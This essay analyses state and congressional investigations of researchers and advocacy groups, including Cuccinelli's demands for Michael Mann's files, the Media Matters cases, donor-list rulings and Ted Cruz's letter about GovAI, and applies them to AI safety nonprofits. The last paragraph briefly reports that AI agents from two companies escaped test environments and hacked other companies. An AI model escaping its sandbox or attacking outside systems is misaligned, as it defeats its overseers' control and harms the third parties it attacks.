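Mann taught at the university from 1999 to 2005, before moving to Penn State. On April 23, 2010, five months after the Climategate leak, Cuccinelli served identical civil investigative demands on the university and its governing corporation. He relied on the Virginia Fraud Against Taxpayers Act, which penalizes anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for state money. A violator owed the state $5,500 to $11,000 plus three times the state's losses.

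The demands listed five research grants, worth about $466,000 in total according to the University of Virginia (2010). Cuccinelli wanted everything Mann had submitted to get the grants, everything he had produced with them, the computer code he had used in his daily research since January 1999, and all his correspondence with 39 named scientists and academics. The American Association of University Professors (2011) and three other groups described these requests in a brief supporting the university. Cuccinelli also asked for every document "in any way related to" the correspondence, whether or not it concerned a grant.

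Cuccinelli had a reasonable argument for investigating. A scientist who gets public money by presenting data he knows to be false has committed fraud, just like a contractor who bills for work he never did. Graham's *Cuccinelli* reproduces a statement in which the attorney general said that the law on misusing taxpayers' money is the same at a university as at any other state agency. Cuccinelli said he was not investigating Mann's scientific conclusions. He could also fairly say that investigators ask for documents because they don't yet know what happened.

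Cuccinelli used Climategate to support his appeal. He noted that Mann had received the email in which Phil Jones wrote about "Mike's Nature trick", and that one of the British inquiries had since called the resulting graph misleading. At the very least, he argued, Mann had devised a way of splicing data that could mislead people, had learned that others were using it, and had said nothing.

But none of this was about anything Mann had told Virginia. Scientists at the University of East Anglia had made the misleading graph. Cuccinelli also questioned Mann's own "hockey stick" graph, which showed temperatures falling slightly from the year 1000 and then rising in the 20th century. Mann had published it in papers from 1998 and 1999, before he came to the university. To show a violation, Cuccinelli needed a false statement in a grant application or a request for payment, and the professors' brief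 says he never identified one. He suggested that scientific jargon might mislead a grantmaker who didn't know its specialized meaning, but his only example from Mann was an email to another scientist.

Critics also suspected a political motive. Cuccinelli had sued the federal government over its regulation of greenhouse gases (Helderman, 2010). According to FIRE, a group that defends free speech at universities, the university pointed out that the demands came a week after Virginia had asked to add the Climategate emails to its case against the Environmental Protection Agency. The timing was a reason to doubt that Cuccinelli cared only about grant money, though it doesn't prove that he wanted Mann's emails for that case.

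Even Steve McIntyre, the Canadian critic whom Jones had tried to keep away from his data, opposed the investigation. In Climate Audit's *Cuccinelli v Mann* (2010), he wrote that any problems with the work of Mann or Jones were at most academic misconduct, which universities should deal with. He thought the universities had done this badly so far, but he didn't think that justified a fraud investigation.

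### The university's change of mind

At first the university said it had no choice but to comply, according to *University May Fight Cuccinelli Demand* (McNeill, 2010). Cuccinelli said he had agreed to the university's requests for a later deadline, a narrower demand and permission to hire outside lawyers.

The ACLU of Virginia and the professors' association then wrote to the university, asking it to defend academic freedom in court. The university's Faculty Senate warned of a "chilling effect" on science worldwide. On May 14 the governing board hired the law firm Hogan Lovells. Days later, 800 Virginia scientists and academic leaders called on Cuccinelli to stop, in a letter that the Union of Concerned Scientists helped organize, as Common Dreams (2010) reported. On May 27, the original deadline, the university asked a court in Albemarle County to set the demands aside.

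Mann had a lot at stake in that decision but did not control it, because the university held the files and had received the demands, and he no longer worked there. He might not have had an academic freedom claim of his own, either. In *Urofsky v. Gilmore* (2000), the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states said that any constitutional right to academic freedom belongs to the university, not the professor. A university that wants to avoid trouble can therefore give up a protection its researchers were counting on.

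### The 2010 ruling

Judge Paul Peatross heard the case on August 20 and ruled ten days later. He first found in Cuccinelli's favor that the university counted as a "person" under the Act because it is legally a public corporation, and that the attorney general could investigate state grants to its professors.

Peatross nevertheless set the demands aside, because the Act requires each one to state "the nature of the conduct" that may have broken the law. In the demands, Cuccinelli cited three provisions of the Act, listed the grants and said the investigation related to data Mann had presented to get them. Peatross thought a reasonable person should be able to tell from a demand what Mann had supposedly done wrong. When he raised this, Cuccinelli's deputy referred him to the first 15 pages of a brief. Peatross read them and still found it unclear what Mann had done that was "misleading, false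 or fraudulent in obtaining funds".

Peatross also rejected Cuccinelli's claim that courts could not review the decision to issue a demand. The Act requires the attorney general to have "reason to believe" that the recipient holds relevant material. Peatross held that the reason must be objective, since otherwise an attorney general could satisfy the law just by saying that he believed it.

The university announced that Peatross had also barred Cuccinelli from investigating the four federal grants, which slightly overstated the ruling. FIRE's *Judge Sets Aside Virginia Attorney General’s University of Virginia Document Demands* (2010) quotes Peatross as writing that *if* both sides agreed that the grants were federal, Cuccinelli "should not be able to investigate" them. Peatross did say elsewhere that the attorney general could investigate only money that Virginia had paid. But a state supreme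 court justice later read the passage on the grants as conditional, and thought the court knew too little about them to decide the question.

That left one grant, which the university itself had awarded in 2001. The Act took effect on January 1, 2003, so Peatross said Cuccinelli could investigate the grant only if Mann had received some of the money after that date. A new demand could cover Mann's correspondence about the grant's application, approval or payment, but not a decade of messages to 39 people.

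Both sides claimed victory, according to The Hook's *Peatross decides* (2010). Peatross had set the demands aside "without prejudice", so Cuccinelli could try again, and he said the ruling gave him a framework for doing so.

### The academic freedom argument

The professors' association and its allies had made a broader argument in the *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union of Virginia* (2010), that the First Amendment requires a stronger justification than usual when a state demands a scholar's private correspondence. They wanted judges to weigh the attorney general's need for the documents against the risk that researchers would avoid controversial subjects or stop writing frankly to each other. They did not claim that professors are immune from fraud investigations.

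The groups relied mainly on *Sweezy v. New Hampshire* (1957), in which the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a professor's contempt conviction. New Hampshire's attorney general had questioned him about a lecture while investigating "subversive" activities, and he had refused to answer. The groups argued that Cuccinelli was likewise using the content of a professor's work as evidence against him.

Two of the cases cited on appeal would be more useful to a university lab with unpublished tests of an AI model than they were to the University of Virginia. In *Dow Chemical v. Allen* (1982), a federal appeals court refused to make University of Wisconsin researchers hand over notes and raw data from unfinished studies. In *Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998), another upheld a ruling that two academics did not have to give Microsoft material they had gathered for publication. By contrast, Cuccinelli was mainly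 asking about old work, and Mann had left Virginia five years earlier.

Peatross didn't rule on any of this. The university said he had noted that academic freedom should inform such inquiries, while The Hook wrote that he seemed reluctant to create a special privilege. The groups later conceded in their own brief that he had mentioned the argument without discussing its merits. Richard Schragger, a law professor at the university, explained in The Cavalier Daily's *Judge releases ruling in case against U.Va* (2010) that Cuccinelli had not met even the basic requirements for an investigation, so Peatross did not need to decide the constitutional question.

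### The second demand and the legal bill

On September 29, 2010, Cuccinelli issued a new demand about the one remaining grant, a $214,700 award to Mann and two other researchers. He also appealed Peatross's ruling on the first demands. In a statement quoted in The Hook's *Renewed energy* (2010), he said that the hockey stick rested on "suspect data" and that Mann's algorithm would produce the same shape from random numbers.

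This accusation was clearer, but still not obviously one of fraud. If Cuccinelli was right about the algorithm, Mann had used a bad method. But the Act punishes people who *knowingly* make false claims for money, so Cuccinelli also needed some reason to think that Mann knew the method was bad and had used the results to get the grant. The university replied that Cuccinelli was pursuing "the same professor on the same grounds" that Peatross had already found insufficient. It asked the court to set aside the new demand and to pause that dispute during the appeal (University of Virginia, 2010).

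In this version of the case, the university was the supposed victim, because it had awarded the grant that Mann was suspected of lying to get. Yet it was paying a large law firm to stop the investigation.

By early October, the university had spent $352,874.76 in private funds on legal fees. That was well above the value of the only grant still in dispute and about three-quarters of the combined value of all five grants. The university still had to fight the appeal, which lasted until March 2012.

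### Why a state university is not a "person"

On appeal, Cuccinelli argued that Peatross had demanded too much detail. The university argued that Peatross was wrong to apply the Act to it. The justices took up the university's argument first, because if it was right they would not need to consider anything else.

The Act defines a person as "any natural person, corporation, firm, association, organization, partnership, limited liability company, business or trust." Cuccinelli argued that the university fit this definition because its board is a corporation under another Virginia statute.

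Millette (2012), writing for the majority in *Cuccinelli v. Rector and Visitors of University of Virginia*, explained that this was not enough because the university is a state agency as well as a corporation. Under a rule of interpretation the court had applied for more than a century, a general law does not cover the state unless it names the state or necessarily implies that the state is included. The attorney general's office had itself relied on this rule in 1983, when it advised that Virginia Tech, another state university, was generally exempt from such laws.

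Virginia's legislature also named public bodies explicitly when it wanted a law to cover them. Its banking and aircraft laws define "person" to include government bodies. Its Cave Protection Act, like the fraud law, lists corporations but not the government.

Cuccinelli's reading also conflicted with other parts of the Act. The definition of "person" applies both to those who must answer a demand and to those who must pay the state for fraud, while the Act separately defines "Commonwealth" to include every state agency. On his reading, the university would have been both a possible fraudster and part of the government that the fraudster had to repay. State agencies that were corporations would also have been open to these demands, while other agencies would not.

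Finally, the majority read "corporation" in light of the words around it. Firms, partnerships and businesses are private, so the corporations on the list should be private too.

Justice McClanahan disagreed. She pointed out that one section of the Act limits when private citizens can bring certain fraud cases against state agencies, which would make little sense if nobody could bring such a case at all. She also thought an attorney general investigating a fraud on the state would obviously need records from state agencies. These are good points, and the majority admitted that either reading left some inconsistencies in the Act, but it chose the reading it thought disrupted the Act less.

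The court's ruling was more final than Peatross's because it set the demands aside "with prejudice", which meant Cuccinelli could not fix and resend them. His narrower September demand had the same problem, since he had sent it to the same university under the same Act.

But the majority did not address whether Cuccinelli had stated his suspicions clearly enough, and declared every issue except the meaning of "person" moot. It did not rule that climate scientists, or other professors, have any protection from fraud investigations. Mann is a "natural person", so the decision would not have stopped Cuccinelli from sending him a demand, although enforcing it in Pennsylvania would probably have been harder.

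### Which of these arguments an AI safety group could use

The table applies the university's arguments to three kinds of organization. It is analysis, not a summary of court rulings, and the answers depend on which statute an attorney general uses.

| Argument | Private AI nonprofit | Private university | Public university |
|---|---|---|---|
| We are not a "person" under the statute | No | No | Yes under Virginia's fraud law; elsewhere it depends on the definition |
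| The demand doesn't say what we did wrong | Yes, if the statute requires it | Yes, if the statute requires it | Yes, if the statute requires it |
| The money didn't come from the state | Yes against a law on state funds; no against consumer or charity law | The same | The same for outside grants; weaker for the university's own money |
| Academic freedom | Weak | Plausible, but undecided | Plausible, but undecided |

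A private nonprofit or private university could not use the argument that won the case, because the majority reasoned that the definition of "person", which covers any "association" or "organization", describes private bodies. An AI lab at a public university could use the argument in Virginia, but in another state it would first have to check whether the law defines "person" to include public bodies. A public university can also face open records requests. In 2011 an activist group used Virginia's open records law to ask the University of Virginia for the same information, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Science under Attack* (2011).

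An AI nonprofit would do better to ask what it is suspected of doing. Suppose an attorney general demands all its emails with AI researchers and says only that he is investigating "possible violations" of charity law in its statements about AI. This demand would be about as vague as Cuccinelli's. If the statute requires a description of the suspected conduct, the nonprofit can argue, as the University of Virginia did, that the demand is invalid.

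Little legal authority supports this argument. One trial judge adopted it, and the only justice to consider it on appeal agreed with him. She did not agree that a demand must also state the attorney general's reason to believe that the recipient has relevant documents. A judge in another state could find their reasoning persuasive but would not have to follow it.

A win might also be temporary. The attorney general could return with a specific fundraising email, such as one claiming that donations had stopped the release of a dangerous AI model, and explain why he thinks it was false. That would probably be specific enough. Even then, the nonprofit could argue that the new demand should cover only documents about that claim. Peatross similarly limited any future demand by Cuccinelli to a single grant.

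The argument about federal grants matters less for most AI nonprofits, because a group that has never asked a state for money has made no claim that could violate a law like Virginia's. An attorney general would more likely use consumer or charity law, as New Jersey's did against First Choice, and look for false statements to donors rather than to the state.

Academic freedom is a weaker argument for a nonprofit than for a university, because courts have mostly described it as protecting universities and their faculty. A research institute could cite *Cusumano*, which was about confidential research materials, but a campaign group would do better to rely on the associational privilege. Either could also bring its own constitutional claims against the attorney general.

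The larger difficulty is paying to contest a demand. The University of Virginia could draw on private funds, and the attorney general had to persuade a court before he got any documents. But the university still had to start the court case itself. In January 2011, some Virginia senators proposed requiring the attorney general to get court approval before issuing a demand, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Cuccinelli’s misuse of the FCA* (2011). With such a rule, a three-person nonprofit would not have to hire a lawyer just to make an attorney general explain what he was investigating.

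## What limits investigations of advocacy groups and researchers by agencies and Congress?

An advocacy group can sue a state attorney general or federal agency that investigates it as punishment for its speech. Media Matters, a liberal nonprofit that monitors conservative media, has successfully sued Missouri, Texas and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on these grounds. Congress is much harder to stop, because the Constitution protects its members from lawsuits over their official work and judges won't examine their motives. Few officials have targeted AI safety groups so far. In the best-documented case, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Justice Department in 2024 to ask about a British institute, but he demanded nothing from the institute itself.

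### What a retaliation claim requires

In a retaliation lawsuit, a group argues that an official used government power to punish its protected speech. The group has to prove that the First Amendment protected what it said, that the official's action would deter a person of "ordinary firmness" from speaking again, and that the official acted because of the speech.

Causation is usually the hardest part to prove. Officials rarely admit to revenge, and courts start by presuming that agencies act in good faith. Even an official who did want revenge can win by showing that he would have investigated anyway. Suppose an AI safety group embarrasses an attorney general in a report, and also falsely tells its supporters that a donor will match their gifts. The attorney general may welcome an excuse to investigate, but the false fundraising claim would be a good enough reason even without the report.

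The claim works only against the government, so Encode could not have used it against OpenAI. But it lets a group challenge a demand that is valid on paper. The University of Virginia defeated Attorney General Ken Cuccinelli's demand for Michael Mann's files without proving his motive, but a more carefully drafted demand would leave a group with little to argue except motive.

### Media Matters against the Texas attorney general

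On November 16, 2023, Media Matters reported that X, Elon Musk's social media platform, had placed big companies' ads next to antisemitic posts, and that Musk had endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit." The next day Stephen Miller, an adviser to Donald Trump, posted that fraud is a crime and that there were many conservative state attorneys general. Missouri's attorney general replied that his team was looking into it.

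X sued Media Matters on November 20. The same day, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced an investigation under a state consumer protection law, and his office soon sent a civil investigative demand. It covered the group's internal operations and reporting process, who had paid for its work on X, its messages about Musk's purchase of X, and its communications with X employees and major advertisers.

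Media Matters sued Paxton in Washington, where it is based, and won a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks an action while a lawsuit continues. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court there, upheld the injunction in May 2025 (*Media Matters for America v. Paxton*).

The evidence of motive came mostly from Paxton. In his press release, he tied the investigation to Media Matters' reporting and called the group a "radical anti-free speech organization". In interviews, he urged other attorneys general to investigate it too. His office had acknowledged elsewhere that an attorney general can abuse subpoenas to target viewpoints and intimidate organizations.

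Media Matters supported its claims of harm with detailed sworn statements. Its chief operating officer said staff had become unwilling to discuss related subjects even with each other, outside groups had cut back their work with Media Matters, and the organization had paused similar reporting on at least one other platform. Eric Hananoki, who wrote the article about X, said his editors had turned down two of his pieces and he had left relevant details out of others.

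Paxton argued mainly that Media Matters had no injury to sue over, because it could ignore his demand until a Texas court ordered it to comply. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, reasoning that the group was already changing what it published to avoid creating documents it might later have to hand over.

One of the three judges, Karen Henderson, rejected that reasoning. She thought Media Matters had inflicted most of the harm on itself, out of fear of an order that might never come. She still voted for the group, because losing its partners wasn't its choice. Her distinction may matter to a small AI safety group that works mainly through coalitions. If other nonprofits stop inviting it to sign letters after a demand arrives, that is better evidence of injury than its own decision to drop a project.

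The ruling is a weaker precedent than it looks because Paxton failed to properly contest points that another attorney general probably would. In the trial court, he did not dispute that his investigation was retaliatory. On appeal, he did not properly argue deterrence or causation, and it was too late for him to raise a new argument that nobody can sue over a retaliatory investigation.

Many AI safety groups are in California, where the Ninth Circuit has been less receptive to such lawsuits. In 2022 it dismissed a similar suit by Twitter (now X) against Paxton, who had sent the company a demand after it banned Trump. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought Twitter lost because it had described the effect on its speech too vaguely. Henderson read the decision more broadly, as holding that a demand causes no injury unless a court order backs it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *First Choice* decision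 makes that broader rule hard to defend, at least when a state wants donors' names.

Paxton argued that a court in Washington had no power over a Texas official. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because he had sent his demand there by FedEx, hired someone to deliver it to the group's lawyers, and caused harm there. A nonprofit in Washington may therefore be able to challenge an out-of-state attorney general's demand in a local court.

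### Media Matters against the Federal Trade Commission

In May 2025, with the Texas and Missouri demands both blocked, the FTC sent Media Matters its own 16-page demand, covering 20 categories. The FTC asked for every document the group had produced or received in its lawsuits with X about advertising boycotts, its method of evaluating news and sources, and all documents about 13 other organizations that rate or track websites for misinformation or hate speech. It also asked for every study the group had done on social media advertising, with the data and code needed to reproduce it. A similar request to an AI research institute could include unpublished tests of a company's models.

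Federal law requires the FTC to state in each demand what conduct it is investigating and which law the conduct may have broken. The FTC left both out of its demand to Media Matters and added an explanation seven weeks later, after Media Matters had sued.

Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand in August 2025. She called the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation", according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. The FTC appealed and asked for her order to be suspended during the appeal. In the D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), two of the three judges denied that request.

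This time the agency did contest motive. The majority relied on several kinds of circumstantial evidence:

- Media Matters had faced almost two years of lawsuits and demands over the same article, and courts had already found that two of the demands were probably retaliatory.
- The FTC's demand was very broad, reached into editorial decisions and gave no legal basis.
- While seeking the chairmanship, Andrew Ferguson had promised to stand up to "the radical left" and investigate advertiser boycotts. He had said the FTC needed to act because progressives "fighting disinformation" would not give up.
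- He had then hired three people who had publicly criticized Media Matters, one of whom had called it "scum of the earth".

Judge Justin Walker dissented. He wrote that the FTC was investigating whether advertisers had illegally agreed to boycott certain media outlets, and that Media Matters received only one of 17 demands. The article about X was a year and a half old and had not mentioned the FTC or anyone who ran it. He also pointed out that no decision-maker at the agency had said anything about Media Matters before the investigation began.

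Walker's explanation is plausible for part of the demand. An agency investigating boycotts might well want a watchdog's messages to advertisers, but it is less clear why the FTC needed to know how the group evaluates its news sources. The majority also noted that the FTC had neither shown that its 16 other demands were as broad nor explained why they differed.

But the majority stressed that the facts were unusual, that the case was at an early stage, and that Media Matters still faced "daunting legal hurdles" to winning outright. Few officials announce their targets as freely as Paxton and Ferguson did. If an attorney general disliked an AI safety group but said nothing about it in public, a judge might have only the wording and timing of his demand as evidence of his motive.

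The case ended before the appeals court ruled on the injunction itself. The FTC withdrew the demand three days after the judges heard arguments in April 2026, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. It then moved to drop its appeal. MLex's *US FTC moves to voluntarily dismiss appeal in Media Matters suit* (2026) reported that the FTC said it no longer needed the documents because it had settled with three advertising agencies. Media Matters opposed the motion, suspecting that the FTC wanted to avoid an unfavorable precedent.

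On May 4 the two sides settled. The FTC agreed never to reissue the demand or send Media Matters a substantially similar one, stated in writing that the group was not the target of any investigation, and accepted that any similar future dispute would take place in Washington. Media Matters (2026) called this a "complete and total victory", which is fair with respect to its own files. Other groups gained less, because the FTC avoided a full appellate ruling. They can cite Sooknanan's decision and the order refusing to suspend it, though that order contains warnings.

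### Demands for donor lists

If an official demands the names of a group's donors, the group may have a claim even if it can't prove the official had a bad motive, because forced disclosure of donors can be unconstitutional even when the official is sincere.

In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities raising money in the state to give the attorney general the names of their largest donors. California said it needed the lists to catch fraud, and promised to keep them confidential. The majority agreed that preventing fraud was important, but California was collecting the names from tens of thousands of charities, suspected almost none of them of wrongdoing, and seldom used the lists to start or advance an investigation. It had also accidentally posted many of the lists online.

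The Court held that a state must show that its disclosure rule is substantially related to an important public interest and narrowly tailored to it. California's rule failed the tailoring requirement because the state could have asked for a particular charity's donors when it had some reason to, for example through a subpoena.

*Bonta* is therefore a strong defense against a rule requiring every AI nonprofit to file its donor list with the state. It is a weaker defense against a subpoena to a single nonprofit, which the Court suggested as an alternative. If donors complained that an AI safety group had misled them, an attorney general could argue that his subpoena to the group follows the Court's suggestion.

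New Jersey's attorney general had no such complaints about First Choice, the anti-abortion nonprofit whose donors he wanted to identify. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *9-0 Supreme Court Again Recognizes Disclosure Harms the Freedom of Association* (2026) recounts that the foundation, which had won *Bonta*, urged the justices to treat that decision as controlling.

In a narrower ruling written by Justice Neil Gorsuch, the U.S. Supreme Court held that First Choice could go to federal court at once because the demand was already discouraging donors. The Court then sent the case back to the appeals court in Philadelphia, so the group won only the chance to argue that the demand was unlawful.

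That chance is still valuable, because without it a group might have to make its constitutional arguments in a state court, at a time the attorney general chose, while it lost donors. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026) says the ruling also matters to universities, hospitals and other organizations that hold sensitive information about donors, members or supporters. A demand for ordinary research emails would less clearly count as the same kind of injury, though a group could probably make the argument for emails that reveal its members or confidential partners.

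It is also unsettled how far *First Choice* helps against federal agencies, because the justices left in place older decisions that make some recipients wait to challenge a demand until the agency goes to court. The D.C. Circuit made an exception for Media Matters because the FTC's demand was sweeping and already harming the group's speech. Dreid (2026) reported in *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* that the group saw *First Choice* as support for that exception. Media Matters settled with the FTC three days later, so the appeals court never said whether it agreed.

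### Why Congress is harder to resist

The Constitution says that members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for any speech or debate in either house. Courts read this Speech or Debate Clause broadly and apply it to committee investigations as well as speeches.

The leading case is *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975). The fund supported coffeehouses and underground newspapers near military bases during the Vietnam War. A Senate subcommittee investigating subversion subpoenaed the fund's bank for records that would have shown who its donors were. The fund sued the senators, arguing that they wanted to expose its supporters and silence it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the lawsuit could not proceed because issuing the subpoena was part of the senators' legislative work, and judges could not consider whether they had an improper motive.

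This removes the argument that worked for Media Matters. If a committee chair had said the same things as Ferguson and his staff, a group suing the committee could make very little use of those statements.

Congress must have a legislative purpose for its investigations. It can investigate a subject on which it could pass a law, but it can't use a subpoena to prosecute someone or, as the U.S. Supreme Court put it in *Watkins v. United States* (1957), "to expose for the sake of exposure". In practice this requirement is easy to meet, because Congress could pass laws on AI, tax-exempt charities, foreign lobbying or federal research grants, and an investigation of an AI safety group could concern any of these subjects.

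A current investigation of left-wing nonprofits shows how easily a committee can meet the test. On July 21, 2026, the House Ways and Means Committee subpoenaed the head of The People's Forum, a New York group that has led protests against immigration enforcement and the war in Gaza. The group is one of three the committee subpoenaed over money from Neville Roy Singham. The committee wanted the group's contracts and communications with foreign entities, its communications with Singham, and information about its donors and grant recipients (Sundaram, 2026, *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena*).

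Jason Smith, the committee's Republican chairman, said the documents would help show how the Chinese Communist Party may have exploited American tax law and charities to gain influence. Ways and Means writes tax law, so his stated aim is a legislative purpose on its face. The group's director called the subpoena part of a political attack on opponents of the Trump administration. Dorgan (2026), in *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas, accuse lawmakers of McCarthy-era ‘witch hunt’*, reported that by August The People's Forum and BreakThrough News, another recipient, were accusing the committee of McCarthyism and arguing that the subpoenas violated the First Amendment. The director may be right about the committee's motives, but under *Eastland* that would not let his group sue to stop the subpoena.

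The groups can still raise the First Amendment as a defense to a contempt prosecution, but by then their leaders would risk one to 12 months in jail. Two former Trump advisers, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, each served four months in 2024 for defying subpoenas from a House committee.

The cases on this defense have had different outcomes. John Watkins, a union organizer, answered a congressional committee's questions about himself but refused to name people who had left the Communist Party. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the committee had not made clear what its questioning was about. Two years later, in *Barenblatt v. United States*, the Court upheld the conviction of a former college teacher who would not say whether he had been a Communist, ruling that the government's interest in investigating communism outweighed his rights.

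Advocacy groups got a better result in *Gibson v. Florida Legislative Investigation Committee* (1963). A Florida committee investigating Communists ordered the president of the NAACP's Miami branch to bring its membership records to a hearing so that he could check names against them. He refused and was convicted, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the committee had shown no substantial connection between the branch and Communist activity. By the same logic, a committee that suspects foreign governments of steering AI safety groups should need some evidence about a particular group before it can punish that group for protecting its members' names. To test that argument, the group's director would have to refuse the committee's demand and risk jail.

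A committee can also subpoena a company that holds the group's records, as the Senate did with the fund's bank. A bank or an email provider has little reason to risk contempt for a customer. The customer can sue the company instead of the committee, as Trump did when House committees subpoenaed his accountants and banks for his financial records. In 2020 the U.S. Supreme Court required closer scrutiny of those subpoenas, but largely because he was president, so a nonprofit would be less likely to get the same treatment.

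### The groups that refused Lamar Smith

Defying a committee's subpoena is sometimes safe because the committee can't or won't go through with contempt proceedings. In July 2016, Representative Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, subpoenaed the Union of Concerned Scientists and seven other organizations. He also subpoenaed the attorneys general of New York and Massachusetts, who were investigating whether ExxonMobil had misled the public and investors about climate change.

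Smith wanted the groups' communications with the attorneys general and with each other. He said that activists and state officials were working together to punish companies, nonprofits and scientists for their views on climate change, and that this threatened research his committee oversaw. The first claim had some basis, since state investigators were demanding decades of internal documents from a company partly because of what it had said on a contested public issue, and advocates had encouraged them to. ExxonMobil made much the same complaint about the attorneys general that Media Matters later made about Paxton.

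The groups replied that the First Amendment protects asking state officials to enforce the law, and that a House science committee had no authority to supervise state fraud investigations. They all refused to hand over what Smith wanted. In September he held a hearing about his authority to issue the subpoenas, at which most of the law professors he had invited supported him. But the House never voted to hold any of the recipients in contempt, and the subpoenas expired when that Congress ended in January 2017.

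Because no court ruled, we can learn little from the episode about whether the groups were legally right. Politics also helped them. To get a prosecution, Smith would have needed the support of the full House and then of President Obama's Justice Department, which was unlikely to prosecute environmentalists over their contacts with Democratic attorneys general. A group takes a bigger risk by refusing a committee's demands when the same party controls the House and the Justice Department.

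### The misinformation researchers

The universities that studied election misinformation cooperated with Congress and had a harder time. In 2020, the Stanford Internet Observatory and a University of Washington center co-founded by Kate Starbird, a professor who studies online rumors, helped set up the Election Integrity Partnership. It tracked false and misleading claims about voting and reported some of the posts to social media companies. State and local election officials could also send it posts to examine.

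The House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Republican Jim Jordan, suspected that federal officials had used the researchers to get around the First Amendment, which bars the government from ordering a platform to delete lawful political speech but doesn't stop a university from suggesting it. The committee asked both universities for records in March 2023, subpoenaed Stanford in April and interviewed Starbird in June.

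In a November 2023 report, the committee published an email in which an employee of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in the partnership, said they had set up the partnership at the request of the federal cybersecurity agency. The committee also obtained the partnership's internal records of flagged posts, including some by conservative politicians and commentators. Congress could legitimately ask whether officials were using private researchers to influence what Americans could say online, and the emails were relevant to that question.

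The researchers disputed the committee's interpretation. They said the idea had come from Stanford students who had interned at the agency, and that the platforms made their own decisions. By the partnership's count, the platforms had removed, labeled or restricted about 35% of the links it reported, which suggests they didn't treat its reports as orders. In June 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in a related lawsuit against the Biden administration that the plaintiffs had not shown that officials were likely responsible for the removal of their posts. The ruling ended their request for an injunction without deciding whether officials had broken the law.

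Besides the investigation, Stanford and several researchers faced a lawsuit filed in May 2023 by two activists. The activists' lawyers came from America First Legal, a group founded by Stephen Miller, who also had a part in the Media Matters dispute. Because the University of Washington is a public body, Starbird's center there also had to handle a stream of public-records requests. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that the lawsuits and investigations had cost Stanford millions of dollars in legal fees.

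Alex Stamos, the Stanford observatory's founding director, stepped down in late 2023. In June 2024 Platformer reported that Stanford was dismantling the observatory. The university had not renewed the contract of Renée DiResta, its research manager, and other staff had left or were looking for work elsewhere. Jordan celebrated the news as a win for free speech.

Stanford denied shutting the observatory down because of outside pressure. It said the program's founding grants were running out and that work on child safety and other subjects would continue. But it also said it was worried about lawsuits and congressional investigations that discourage research.

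Both accounts are probably partly true. Grants run out, and many research programs shrink when their first funder leaves. But a program that brings its university millions in legal bills and a fight with a House committee will have more trouble than most replacing its grants. Starbird's center faced much of the same pressure and kept studying election rumors through the 2024 election, so the pressure didn't make closure inevitable.

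The researchers could also make little use of the legal limits described above. Stanford, not the observatory, had to decide how to answer the subpoena, and neither could realistically have sued Jordan for retaliation because of the Speech or Debate Clause.

### What officials have done about AI safety groups

In November 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the attorney general about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit that researches AI policy (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He argued that GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department and disclose what they do and who pays them.

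Cruz listed GovAI's political activities. GovAI was hosting an AI safety conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. It had also commented on federal AI policies and spoken at a Senate forum, and its staff had lobbied officials in Washington. Federal draft guidance on the misuse of AI models cited it several times. Cruz also described GovAI's American branch as a shell with a "virtual office".

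The letter shows that GovAI is foreign and tries to influence American policy, as GovAI had openly stated in its own annual report. Its case on the law's other requirements is weaker. Cruz called GovAI a foreign *principal*, but the law requires the principal's *agent* to register. He pointed to research collaborations with the British institute, but offered no evidence that the British government had directed or paid for GovAI's lobbying. He could have argued more coherently that the American branch was acting for its British parent.

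Cruz's point about researchers applies more widely. The law exempts people engaged only in academic or scientific work, but he cited Justice Department advice that any political activity forfeits the exemption. On that reading, a foreign-run institute that works almost entirely on technical papers could have to consider registering because it commented on one proposed rule.

Cruz asked the department to provide, by December 12, 2024, evidence of any registration by GovAI, its correspondence with GovAI about registering, and its communications with GovAI or foreign counterparts under a departmental AI initiative. He sent no subpoena or request for documents to GovAI, which said it was aware of his request, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024). As a member of the minority, he could not have forced GovAI to answer. Republicans took control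 of the Senate in January 2025, and Cruz became the committee's chairman. The following month, however, the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, told prosecutors to reserve criminal charges under the act for conduct resembling traditional espionage, which makes a prosecution over policy comments unlikely.

In the letter, Cruz also connected AI safety to the dispute over misinformation research. He wrote that people who exaggerate the dangers of AI want control over "information flow", and compared federal guidance on AI risks to what he called the censorship of Americans during the 2020 election and the pandemic. A committee that accepted this comparison could investigate AI safety researchers much as Jordan investigated Stanford, by asking for their correspondence with the federal officials who write the guidance. It could also follow the example of the Singham investigation, since some AI safety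 groups have foreign staff, partners or funders.

No government subpoena or investigative demand to an AI safety group has become widely known since then. This is only modestly reassuring, because such demands are often confidential at first and a small nonprofit may prefer not to publicize one.

The well-publicized official demands of 2026 went to AI companies. In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies (Stanciuc 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). CBS News reported in October that the FTC's subpoenas to the same two companies were also about safety incidents. These officials were asking whether the companies had been careful enough, which many AI safety groups want them to ask.

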